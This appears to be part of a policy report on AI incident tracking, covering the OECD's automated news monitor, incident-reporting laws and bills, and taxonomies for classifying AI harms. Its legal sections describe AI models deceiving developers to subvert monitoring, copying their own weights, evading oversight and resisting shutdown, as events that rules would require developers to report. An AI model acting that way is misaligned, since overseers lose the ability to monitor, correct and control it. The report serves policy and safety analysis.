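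Several optional questions would interest someone who studies AI failures. They cover whether the training data, the model or an interaction between AI systems played a part, how much autonomy the system had, and how to reproduce the incident. Early list-keepers who worked from press reports could rarely answer the question about reproducing an incident. The choices for the mandatory question about the AI's role include "direct cause", "contributing factor", "failure to act" and "human error". Another choice combines "overreliance and intentional misuse", which could put a patient who trusted a chatbot too much in the same category as someone who used AI to commit fraud.

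The severity question offers the five labels from the definitions, from hazard to disaster, and a space for "other", but no option for a near miss. Perset and colleagues knew that the AI Incident Database includes near misses, since they describe it as an index of "harms or near harms".

The framework specifies what a report should contain and lets whoever collects the reports design the form. It is meant to complement national schemes such as the EU's. The OECD has not finished its own form. In 2023 it planned to let the public submit incidents to the monitor, and in December 2026 it described that process as "currently being developed".

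### How the monitor works

For now, all the entries come from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out five steps, which have applied since November 2024:

1. Event Registry, a company that collects world news, groups articles about the same happening into an event and tags it with concepts. The OECD retrieves the events with AI-related tags, such as "machine learning" and "self-driving car".
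2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, filters out events that seem irrelevant, based on Event Registry's summaries. A larger model, GPT-4o, then labels each remaining event as an incident, a hazard or unrelated.
3. The models repeat the process for every article in the event, this time using the article's text. The event takes the most common label. If the summary suggests an incident but two of its three articles look like hazards, the event becomes a hazard. If no article looks like either, it drops out.
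4. A third OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and who was affected. It works from three articles by different outlets. The OECD ranks outlets within their own countries, so that large international papers don't crowd out local ones.
5. Software looks for earlier entries about the same event, and o3-mini decides whether to merge them.

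In the fifth step, the software turns each summary into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares two vectors **a** and **b** using their cosine similarity, (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The model then evaluates the ten most similar entries.

The vote among articles protects against a single badly written story, but probably less well than it appears. Suppose the model mislabels one article in five. If its mistakes were independent, a majority of three articles would be wrong about 10% of the time. But newspapers often reprint the same agency report, and if all three articles are copies of one report, the chance of a wrong label is still 20%.

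The monitor adds articles to an event for only four days. The OECD warns that later coverage is likely to be recorded as a separate event. If a robot injures someone in March and the victim sues in September, the monitor could count two incidents. An editor at the AI Incident Database would add reports of the lawsuit to the original incident.

#### Mistakes in the labels

An entry from December 1, 2026, in the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* shows how the steps can go wrong. The software merged two events that had little in common beyond hacking into one entry, titled "AI-Driven Cyberattacks Breach Government and Simulated Networks in UK and Canada". In the UK, OpenAI's GPT-6 models broke into a simulated company network during a test. In Canada, attackers using AI breached real government systems. The Canadian attack also has its own entry from the same day.

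The merged entry is labeled "incident". Each entry has an AI-written explanation of its label. According to this one, the test "demonstrates realized harm", and the testers had turned off some safeguards. But nobody was using the simulated network, and it is hard to see which of the OECD's four harms the test caused. The AI Incident Database normally excludes errors that occur only in testing.

Other events are labeled incidents because the definition is broad. One entry covers data centers that displaced farmland and polluted water in the US. The label is defensible because the definition includes harm to which the development of AI indirectly leads, although no AI system malfunctioned and the buildings would have done the same damage if they had hosted ordinary websites. Another entry concerns parents who sued Google, alleging that its Gemini tools harmed their children's education. The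 model's explanation refers to "realized harm (or at least alleged harm)", which restores the qualification that the OECD's drafters had left out.

The OECD does not verify the news reports, and it warns that the monitor may contain errors and omissions. It is also hard to tell exactly how the labeling works now. The OECD named the same three models in September 2025 and December 2026, by which time OpenAI had moved on to GPT-6. But explanations from 2026 mention categories that the methodology page does not define, such as "complementary information" and "beneficial use", so the OECD has evidently given the models instructions that the page leaves out.

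Before November 2024, the monitor processed entries with traditional machine learning. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, that method included a score for how positive or negative an article was, based on a list of emotionally loaded words and the article's first five sentences. The OECD is now relabeling these older entries with the newer method. Until it finishes, a change in the data around late 2024 could come from the switch in methods.

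### Are warnings hazards?

Many of the monitor's hazards are news stories in which someone says that AI is dangerous. The OECD's *AI Pioneer Geoffrey Hinton Warns of Mass Job Losses* (2025) records a forecast by Hinton, who also put the chance of AI completely replacing humans at 10–20%. According to the entry's explanation, the article describes no realized harm or specific event, but the story counts as a hazard because large-scale unemployment is a credible risk.

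The OECD's *OpenAI Employees Warn of Existential AI Risk and Demand Safety Oversight* (2024) covers letters and interviews in which current and former staff estimated up to a 70% chance of catastrophe. Similar entries include the OECD's *AI Pioneer Yoshua Bengio Warns of Existential Risk from Advanced AI* (2025), about the computer scientist's warning of extinction, and the OECD's *Experts Warn of Existential Risks from Future Superintelligent AI* (2026), about the debate over a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In September 2026 the monitor added the OECD's *Warnings of AI Recursive Self-Improvement and Calls for Caution* (2026), about statements from the UN and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

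These entries largely describe one danger, that people will lose control of very capable AI. The monitor records the danger again whenever someone prominent talks about it. A rise in such entries might mean that the danger has grown, that experts are more worried, or only that a new book about it has come out.

The definition gives the models some basis for including forecasts, since a hazard can be a "circumstance" as well as an event, and Perset and Aranda explicitly include risks. The monitor launched with a checkbox for "future threats only", so the OECD wanted forward-looking news from the beginning. A government planning its AI policy might reasonably want to know what experts fear. The AI Incident Database's editors normally reject forecasts, which makes their record narrower but easier to count.

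Some labels reverse the definition of a hazard. In June 2026 the OECD listed two safety tools as hazards: an AI system that helps lifeguards in German swimming pools spot people who may be drowning, and an app by Mexican students that predicts forest fires. It explained the app's label by saying that its use "could plausibly lead to preventing an AI Incident", although a hazard is supposed to be something that could lead to one. The OECD also wrote in the lifeguard entry that the system could lead to harm if it failed, but the same is true of almost any safety equipment.

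Another June entry contradicts itself. According to its summary, AI-enabled weapons in which the Dutch military is investing already contribute to "lethal effects" in conflict zones. According to its explanation, the article reports no actual harm. The entry is labelled "hazard".

Near misses are surprisingly hard to find. The twenty newest entries at the start of December 2026 consisted of twelve incidents and eight hazards. Four of the hazards were warnings or forecasts:

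- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said that superintelligent AI could wipe out up to $500 trillion in asset values.
- Denmark's central bank warned about cyberattacks and the financial sector's exposure to AI companies.
- The ratings agency Fitch found that about 10% of nearly 3,500 companies could face pressure on their credit ratings if AI disrupted their business.
- A UK regulator told banks to prepare for AI that could break their encryption.

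The other four were a false rumor that an AI lab had cracked a common form of encryption, a plan to put a data center in orbit, Chinese export controls on robots, and a warning from Bangladesh's army about AI-generated misinformation. The army's warning involved fakes already circulating, but none of the eight was a near miss like the one at the pedestrian crossing.

The sixteen newest entries at the end of June also included eight hazards and no near misses. This is a small sample from a few days, and a larger search would surely find some near misses. But their absence here is consistent with the monitor's reliance on news reports, since a newspaper is much more likely to report a central bank's warning than a robot that almost hit someone.

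### Counts and shares

The monitor listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards at the start of December 2026, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database had listed by mid-November. These totals are a poor guide to which record is more complete, because the monitor's includes forecasts, policy announcements and some duplicates.

The methodology page gives two daily rates for new incidents or hazards, around 10 (out of about 1,000 AI-related events) in one place and an average of 30 in another. The true rate in 2026 was between the two. The OECD listed about 15,642 entries in early June and about 18,123 in early October. From early June to the start of December, the total rose by roughly 22 a day, though some of that increase could come from relabeling older events.

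The figures for how much news the monitor takes in also conflict. The methodology page says that Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day. At the launch in 2023, the OECD described 150,000 sources and more than a million stories a day. Someone may have confused articles with sources, but if Event Registry's coverage did change, the number of incidents the monitor found would have changed too.

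Because the volume of AI news keeps growing, the OECD also reports incidents and hazards as a share of all the AI-related events it detects. At the AAAI conference in Singapore in January 2026, the OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents was rising while this share remained stable. On the monitor's home page, however, it says that incidents have "actually gone down as a share of all AI news". The two statements may refer to different periods. Both compare incidents with how much journalists write about AI, not with how much people use it.

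A stable share makes it less likely that the raw counts mean AI is getting into the news mainly because it is hurting people. If that were the reason, incidents should make up a growing part of the coverage. Instead, reports of incidents have grown no faster than stories about new products, investment and everything else the tags pick up.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (February 2026) sorts media reports from the monitor into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health, and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. Some themes' shares grew, others declined, and a third group received attention only intermittently.

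A theme can become more common even as its share of entries declines. If privacy cases fell from 10% to 8% of entries while the total doubled, the number of privacy cases would still have risen by 60%. Intermittent themes are harder to interpret, because a burst of coverage might follow a burst of harm or a single lawsuit that many newspapers reported.

The OECD seems to have become more careful about how it describes the monitor. At the end of June 2026, it described the monitor at the top of the home page as an "automated monitor of incidents and hazards from public sources". By December it had changed this to "automated media discourse monitor of AI incidents and hazards".

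## Reporting rules and trackers that cover events without harm

If an AI model deceives its developer and nobody gets hurt, the developer may be the only one who finds out. The OECD's monitor and the volunteer databases depend on news stories and public submissions, so they will miss most such events. Legislators have begun to require developers to report some of them, but the rules differ in how serious an event must be to qualify.

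An early Chinese regulation, from August 2023, requires providers of generative AI to report any "illegal content" to the government and to give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim. Providers must report such content even if it causes no harm, but the rule concerns what a chatbot writes, and a model could evade its developer's controls without writing anything illegal. American legislators have focused more on loss of control.

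### California's critical safety incidents

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or has started to. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

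- Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

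Only the clause on deception can apply before any harm occurs. The clauses on weights and loss of control require a physical injury. If a thief copied a model's weights and sold them to a criminal gang, the theft would not become a critical safety incident until someone was injured or a catastrophic risk materialized. If a model escaped its developer's control and emptied thousands of bank accounts, the developer would have to report it only if the losses were large enough to count as catastrophic.

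A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. It isn't entirely clear whether the actual harm has to reach those totals. If a model helped someone make a nerve agent that killed three people, its developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized.

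The deception clause applies only when a model deceives its developer, so an agent that lies to a customer about the files it deleted would not qualify. The clause also excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it, so developers don't have to report every successful safety test. On a literal reading, deception during a test of something else, such as programming skill, could still count. The hardest part is judging whether the deception demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgment first, and it has an incentive to find no such increase.

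A developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, a short description, the reasons the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use of the model. The last item matters because outsiders have almost no chance of seeing internal use.

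SB 53 also requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. These summaries resemble hazard reports because they are required even if no event has occurred.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, has the same four clauses. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), gives developers 72 hours to report once they have facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so a company can't postpone the deadline by prolonging its investigation. The law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that penalties can reach $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.

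### The EU's serious incidents

Under the EU AI Act, a serious incident has to lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The clause on rights does not require an injury, so illegal discrimination by a hiring system could qualify. But the breach must have happened. A model that hides its behavior from its developer would not meet this definition unless one of the four results followed.

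The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details for the most capable general-purpose models. Independent experts drafted it, and signing is voluntary. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies that don't sign still have to show in some other way that they comply with the Act. The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission's powers to enforce them began a year later.

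Signatories have two to 15 days to make a first report, depending on the incident's severity, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology. They then send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports cover the chain of events, the model's involvement and the root cause, considerably more than California requires. Signatories must also look for incidents in media reports, research papers and incident databases, so a volunteer's entry in the AI Incident Database could prompt a company to investigate its own model.

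ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organization that works on responsible AI, notes that the code covers a serious disruption of critical infrastructure if someone reasonably suspects that the model caused it, even if the developer has no proof. The disruption itself must still be real.

The code comes closest to covering harmless events where it requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days. These breaches include a model copying its own weights out of the developer's systems. If nobody exploits such a breach, it does not fit easily under any of the Act's four results, so the code seems to go somewhat further than the definition it is supposed to implement. Companies send the reports to regulators, and the code does not oblige them to publish the reports.

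### Two bills that drop the injury requirement

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would require developers to report more events that harm no one. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a July bill from California Republican Jay Obernolte, uses California's four clauses but removes the words about death and injury, so any theft of a frontier model's weights or any loss of control would count. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Nathaniel Moran of Texas introduced in June, goes further and covers some dangerous abilities as well as events. It went to the Energy and Commerce Committee on June 25, and Moran is its only sponsor (LegiScan, 2026).

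| What happens | California and New York | FRONTIER Act (bill) | AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steals a model's weights | Report if death or injury results | Report | Report, along with credible attempts |
| Loss of control of a model | Report if it causes death or injury | Report | Report, along with the model's attempts to evade oversight |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Report if catastrophic risk is materially higher | Same as California | Report |
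| Luck prevents a serious event | No separate duty | No separate duty | Report |
| A model gains a dangerous ability | No separate duty | No separate duty | Report if the risk could be serious |

None of the three texts defines "loss of control". This hardly matters in California, because an injury has to follow, and injuries are easy to recognize. Where a text lacks that condition, the phrase determines what developers have to report. An agent that keeps deleting someone's emails after she tells it to stop is out of her control in an ordinary sense, but Obernolte probably doesn't want a federal report about it.

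Moran's bill avoids the phrase by listing behaviors: attempts to evade human oversight, deceive operators or evaluators, bypass safeguards, resist shutdown, or obtain unauthorized access. It excludes behavior that appears only in a test designed to elicit it, but only if the model is not in production and the test does not indicate that the model would behave the same way in real use. This exclusion is narrower than California's, because a test result that predicts real behavior would have to be reported.

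The bill also has an unusually clear definition of a near miss. Developers would have to report a serious event that was reasonably likely but did not happen "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" they had in place. These circumstances include a third party's intervention and a user's lack of ability or intent to cause harm. The AI Incident Database's editors use almost the same test for near harm. However, the bill would cover only models that the Commerce Department decided could pose significant risks to national security or public safety.

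The main problem with Moran's list is that it could require too many reports. Suppose a model tries to get around a safeguard in one of every 100,000 sessions, and people run ten million sessions a day. Its developer would have to report 100 events a day, most of them probably trivial, such as a coding agent editing a file it was supposed to leave alone. The bill requires the Commerce Department to minimize undue reporting burdens, so officials could perhaps let developers group similar cases, much as the AI Incident Database does with variants.

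#### What the public would learn

Each of these rules keeps the individual reports from the public.

| Rule | Who receives reports | Usual deadline | Later summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Yearly from 2027 |
| RAISE Act, New York | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Commerce Department | 72 hours | Yearly from 2028 |
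| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Commerce Department | 7 days | None, though congressional leaders would be told |

California exempts the reports from its public records law. The yearly summaries, which go to the governor and legislature, contain only anonymized totals and leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some of this secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how a model got past its developer's monitoring might help someone else do the same. But an engineer at another company can't learn how to prevent deception from the number of reports California received. A database like McGregor's, where a product manager can look up what went wrong with a similar product, needs much more detail.

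### McGregor on liability

Companies rarely share accounts of what their AI systems did wrong, even where no law forbids it. McGregor argued in June 2026 that they have a strong legal reason. Under tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, a plaintiff must establish a harm to sue for damages. A catalog of AI incidents is by definition a catalog of harms. A company that keeps a frank catalog may have to hand it over in a lawsuit, where it would give the plaintiff evidence of harm.

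McGregor thinks the pressure is growing. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and around 2,000 other lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. The chatbot company Character.AI has settled a case over a teenager's suicide, and OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits. The companies that best understand their systems' failures therefore have the most to lose by recording them.

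They still collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints, bug reports and notes on model flaws. These contain much of the same information without describing it as harm.

Governments could be an alternative, since US agencies already collect reports of plane crashes, bad reactions to drugs and dangerous consumer products, but companies resist giving an agency data that could increase their liability. McGregor notes that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had to fight for its authority to collect and distribute such data, and that this authority is still contested. Software has never been under similar scrutiny. Security data is politically easier to collect, because warnings about vulnerabilities benefit companies as well as the public, and governments have decades of experience with systems such as CVE.

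He therefore advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers translate them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He advises governments to start with AI security incidents, label them clearly as such, and add other safety incidents once they have the capacity.

The proposal for companies would probably make individual products safer, but it gives up the shared learning that McGregor built the database for. Competitors can't learn from a company's incidents if its lawyers turn them into private requirements. The proposal also makes it harder for a person injured by a robot to show that the company knew about the fault, because it is designed to keep the records they might need from becoming a "litigation liability." McGregor believes that safety depends on a blameless culture, which treats the first occurrence of a problem as a chance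 to learn. That is easier to accept when the injured person can get compensation another way.

Starting with security has a different drawback. There is no attacker behind the software that can't detect worn paint at a crossing, or the algorithm that wrongly flagged Dutch families for fraud. If governments lose the political will to continue after the security phase, they will have a good record of attacks on AI but almost none of accidents. It is also unclear whether a model that deceives its developer would count as a security incident. Nobody has broken in, but the model is getting around controls much as a dishonest employee would. A government that followed McGregor's advice would have to settle this early, because these may be the events it most needs to know about. McGregor himself has warned, with Kathrin Grosse in work for the OECD, that security methods don't fit every kind of AI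 incident.

To address the liability problem, Moran's bill would bar anyone from using a developer's report, or material created solely to prepare it, as evidence against that developer in court, or from demanding either during a lawsuit. Governments could use the information to respond to a danger or enforce the reporting duty, but not otherwise to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action. Failure to report could cost a developer up to $2 million a day.

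This protection is weaker for the records McGregor has in mind. A log that engineers keep to improve a product was not created solely for the government, so a plaintiff could still ask for it. The bill also leaves developers liable for anything that people can prove from other sources. Some regulators would object that they might learn from a report that a model resists shutdown but be unable to base a rule for its developer on that report. Wei and Heim suggest running separate systems for learning and accountability. Moran has chosen a system for learning, with a penalty to make companies take part.

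### Reporting flaws instead of incidents

A database can also record weaknesses that could lead to harm instead of the harm itself. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would set up a national database of such weaknesses. Deborah Ross, a North Carolina Democrat, introduced the bill on June 18, 2026 with one colleague from each party (U.S. House of Representatives, *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, 2026). The House Science Committee then adopted a revised text and voted 29–0 to send the bill to the full House (House Science Committee, *Opening Statement*).

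The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026) defines an AI flaw as "a set of conditions or behaviors" that allow someone or something to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects. A flaw can exist without malicious intent or any related harm.

H.R. 9333 is broad enough to cover the delivery robot's trouble with worn paint, which neither the CVE list nor the AI Incident Database would normally accept on its own. An engineer could report it before the robot left the depot. Many of the laboratory failures on the early lists might also qualify, but a Go program's defeat probably would not, because losing a game doesn't violate this kind of policy.

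The bill does not define the other troublesome terms. It requires NIST, the US standards institute, to bring together companies, researchers, civil society groups and others to consider definitions of nine of them: vulnerabilities, failure modes, accidents, failures, hazards, catastrophes, misuse, incidents and adverse events. The bill lists all nine under the heading of flaws, which is odd because accidents and catastrophes are events, while a flaw is a condition or behavior. McGregor expects agreement on the terms and thresholds to be politically difficult.

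The bill would require NIST to build a database of flaws or adapt an existing one. For incidents, NIST would only seek to convene people to develop definitions, separate security from safety, and assess whether voluntary tracking would be useful and worth the cost. It would report to Congress within three years. The Office of Congresswoman Ross called her previous version, which the same committee also passed, the AI *Incident* Reporting and Security Enhancement Act. The change of title fits McGregor's account of which data is easier to collect, though the sponsors may have had other reasons for the change.

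The bill is modeled on the National Vulnerability Database, a widely used catalog of software weaknesses run by NIST, and the Office of Congresswoman Ross says it would create similar processes for AI. Software vendors take part in the database partly because they can often fix a weakness and tell customers to update. AI flaws can be harder to fix. For example, developers may be able to make deception less common in a model without eliminating it, so an entry might stay open for as long as anyone uses the model.

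Flaw reports don't remove the risk of a lawsuit either. If a company reports in March that its robot can't detect worn paint and the robot breaks someone's wrist in May, the report is good evidence that the company knew about the flaw. H.R. 9333 makes reporting voluntary and has no protection like the one in Moran's bill, so a cautious lawyer might advise against reporting the flaws most likely to injure someone.

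Like the CVE list, a database of flaws would give little information about how often events occur. Counting events requires someone to record them, and outsiders see only some of them. Wei and Heim found that existing public trackers, including the AI Vulnerability Database, often lack the information needed to learn from a failure and have little support from industry. The AI Vulnerability Database takes submissions from anyone. Most of the AI Incident Database's top contributors came from civil society.

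They suggest using several channels because different people see different things. US aviation regulators run at least eight voluntary reporting programs for groups such as pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers. One study estimated that regulators were receiving reports of 91% of collisions between aircraft and wildlife. Most reports came through one system, but air traffic staff supplied 7% of the total and added information to another 7%.

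California has the beginnings of this for AI. Anyone can report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, although the office only has to review reports from developers. Employees have a separate, legally protected channel, and from 2027 the state's attorney general will publish anonymized yearly totals from it. An engineer who thinks her employer wrongly dismissed a case of deception can therefore report it to the state.

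## Classifying incidents by harm or by cause

After editors accept an incident, they have to decide what to record about it. Suppose a delivery robot breaks a pedestrian's wrist because its camera software missed a crossing with worn paint. A record of the injury lets a city official count the case among road injuries, while a record of the software failure lets an engineer at another company check for the same flaw. An entry could contain both, but most people who have classified AI incidents have concentrated on one.

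### Scott and Yampolskiy's codes

Three years after Yampolskiy published his timeline of failures, he and Peter Scott wrote *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (2019), which classifies each failure on four dimensions.

| Dimension | What it covers | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Consequences | Who the failure affected, and how | Physical, mental, emotional or financial for individuals; financial or cultural for corporations; financial, social or cultural for communities |
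| Agency | How far people intended it | Accidental, negligent, intentional, malicious |
| Preventability | How hard it would have been to prevent | Trivial, some difficulty, great difficulty, unpreventable |
| Lifecycle stage | When the problem entered the product | Concept, design, development, testing, operation, decommissioning |

Scott and Yampolskiy use the death of Elaine Herzberg as an example. In March 2018 an Uber test car hit her as she walked her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to early reports, the software had treated her as a false positive, because reacting to too many real false positives had made the ride jerky. They coded the failure as negligent, preventable with some difficulty, introduced during testing and physically harmful to an individual. They use "negligent" to mean that someone could have foreseen the failure but didn't, not as a legal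 judgment.

The code for testing may be wrong. In November 2019, federal investigators released documents on the crash. Beene and Levin (2019) reported in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018* that Uber had not programmed the car to recognize and react to jaywalkers. That sounds more like a design flaw, which has a different code. The code for consequences didn't depend on the documents, because Herzberg's death was already known.

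However, the consequence codes don't show how bad a consequence was, or even whether it happened. The digital assistant that called its user Ambulance has the same code for physical consequences as Herzberg's death. Scott and Yampolskiy also give that code to the killer machines in the *Terminator* films, which they include as a hypothetical failure. They also concede that judgments about agency and preventability are subjective.

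Some of their cases would have broken Yampolskiy's 2016 rules. They define a failure as a system not performing its expected function, but they also count Chinese software that blocks mentions of the Tiananmen Square massacre. They acknowledge that the software works exactly as intended, and call it a failure because many Western observers would consider the consequences socially harmful. So Yampolskiy was already choosing some cases because of their harm a year before the AI Incident Database opened.

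### CSET's harm framework

CSET, the Georgetown research center, built its framework while classifying incidents from the AI Incident Database. Hoffmann and Frase (2023), in *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, require four elements for an AI harm:

1. An entity, such as a person, a company or a place
2. A harm that the entity suffered or could have suffered
3. A direct link between that harm and the system's behavior
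4. An AI system

The requirement of a direct link excludes some accidents that involve AI. In 2017, for example, a driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not applied its brakes after a maintenance check. The train used AI, but the AI's behavior did not cause the crash.

CSET's definition of AI leaves out rule-based and statistical formulas, so it excludes other cases. For decades, doctors used a formula for kidney function that underestimated the risk to Black patients, probably affecting the care of tens of thousands of people. Hoffmann and Frase don't count this as AI harm, but the AIAAIC repository would probably include it because it also covers algorithms.

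#### Tangible and intangible harm

Tangible harm is harm that other people can observe and verify, such as a broken arm or lost income. Even scraped skin counts in the AI Incident Database's version of the framework. Intangible harm can't usually be observed directly. An onlooker might see a child cry while watching a violent video, but the video could do the same harm without any tears.

CSET separates tangible from intangible harm because its annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, a Scottish soccer club's AI camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Some people would say this disappointed the fans, while others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress. Annotators agreed most consistently about deaths. An analyst who wants reliable numbers can therefore choose to count only tangible harms,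 but this will leave out much of the discrimination and abuse in the database.

For the database, CSET's annotators record only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content such as hate speech, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and harm to rights or democratic norms. They don't have separate categories for psychological harm or invasions of privacy, although Hoffmann and Frase thought later editions might add them.

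#### How close the harm came

Annotators also record how close a tangible harm came to happening. By Hoffmann and Frase's definitions, the delivery robot's collision would be a harm event and the bystander's rescue would be a near miss. The empty crossing would be a harm issue, because the same failure could plausibly hurt someone later. Harm issues also include weaknesses people noticed before any event, such as car sensors that work poorly in snow.

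Annotators assess each part separately. Under the AI Incident Database's instructions, they first decide whether tangible harm occurred, without considering whether AI was involved. This makes it easier to find the source of a disagreement, since two people might agree about an injury but not about whether the software was AI. For intangible harm, CSET does not try to separate events from issues, because the reports often lack the detail needed to do so.

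#### What changed between the two editions

CSET published classifications of 100 incidents under the 2021 first edition of its taxonomy. Its annotators rated each incident's severity, judged how deliberate it was and chose from three broad technical causes. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page gives a total for each cause, and these add up to more than 100 because an incident can have several causes.

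| Cause | Meaning | Incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The system's behavior did not match what its designers or operators really wanted | 45 |
| Robustness | The system became unsafe because of changes in its environment or inputs | 35 |
| Assurance | People could not adequately monitor or control the system | 16 |
| Unknown or unclear | – | 22 |

The edition Hoffmann and Frase described in 2023 uses the four-part test for AI harm and divides harm into tangible and intangible. Their description includes no field for technical causes and no severity rating, which they planned to add later. The change made the data more useful for studying who was harmed and how, but less useful for studying what went wrong.

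The four-part test also affects comparisons between sectors. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 14 of the 16 incidents in law enforcement meet CSET's definition of AI harm, but only six of the 15 in education do. Education therefore has almost as many incidents as law enforcement, but fewer than half as many that pass the test.

#### Causes return in 2025

Two years later, CSET returned to classifying incidents by cause. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorted a random sample of 200 incidents from the database into six mechanisms. Three are intentional: harm by design, misuse and attacks on AI systems. The other three are AI failures, failures of human oversight and "integration harm", which occurs when a working system has bad effects in the setting where it is used.

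Starbucks' scheduling software is an example of integration harm. It matched workers' shifts to predicted customer traffic, as intended, but left them with erratic hours and incomes. Scott and Yampolskiy had called the software a failure. The difference matters when choosing a fix, because better traffic predictions would not have given the workers steadier hours.

Failures of human oversight can be just as serious. A testing company used voice recognition to look for cheating on an English test that immigrants to the UK took, and the software flagged 97% of the recordings. Two employees had to agree before the company invalidated a result, but it still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests. The government canceled visas and began deportations. A purely technical account would explain the false alarms but not why people believed so many of them.

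AI failures were the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents. The Waterloo researchers put only 10% of their AIAAIC cases in a similar group, but they had selected those cases for privacy and ethics.

### Goals, Methods and Failures

The Goals, Methods and Failures scheme (GMF) has the most detailed account of technical causes. Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, presented it at a workshop in February 2023. They accept that outsiders seldom know the exact cause of an incident, so they designed a procedure for making informed guesses:

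1. The annotator reads the reports and labels the system's goal, such as translation. This is nearly always known.
2. The annotator finds earlier incidents in which the system had the same goal, and looks at what technology those systems used.
3. Using the reports, the earlier incidents and expert knowledge, the annotator labels the likely technology.
4. The annotator then looks for earlier incidents that involved the same technology.
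5. With all this information, the annotator labels the likely technical failures.

Annotators mark each label "known" if they are nearly certain of it, or "potential" if they think it is probable. They attach the passages that support the label and can add a comment explaining their reasoning. They can create a new label when no existing one fits.

In the first 41 incidents, 51% of the labels were only "potential". The average incident had 1.2 goals but 3.8 technical failures. Some incidents have several causes. For example, training data may make a system biased, and its developer may be unable to see this because the model is hard to interpret. But annotators who are unsure of the cause can also add several plausible ones.

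Using earlier incidents to classify new ones could spread mistakes. If an annotator guesses that a translation error came from limited training data, the next person to classify a translation error will see that label, and after a few such cases the guess may look like a pattern. The "potential" label and the supporting passages offer some protection if people check them.

According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, the most common "known" failure is failure to generalize (68 incidents), meaning that a system did badly on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Some other common labels aren't clearly causes. "Lack of transparency" (42 incidents) makes a fault harder to diagnose, and "misinformation generation hazard" (36) describes a type of harmful output.

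Pittaras and McGregor estimated that an annotator needs 20 to 30 minutes for an incident that requires new labels and three to five minutes for one that doesn't. Editors were adding roughly 60 incidents a month in the fall of 2026, which would take about five hours to annotate at five minutes each. Finding qualified people is probably harder than finding the time, since the first annotators were PhD-level researchers and engineers.

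### Automated classification with MIT's categories

The third scheme uses a language model instead of human annotators. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tool that sends each incident's reports to Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, in two steps. In the first, the model summarizes the incident, identifies the harms and assigns categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository. The categories are seven domains of risk, 23 subdomains and three labels for the cause: whether a human or an AI was responsible, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether it happened before or after deployment.

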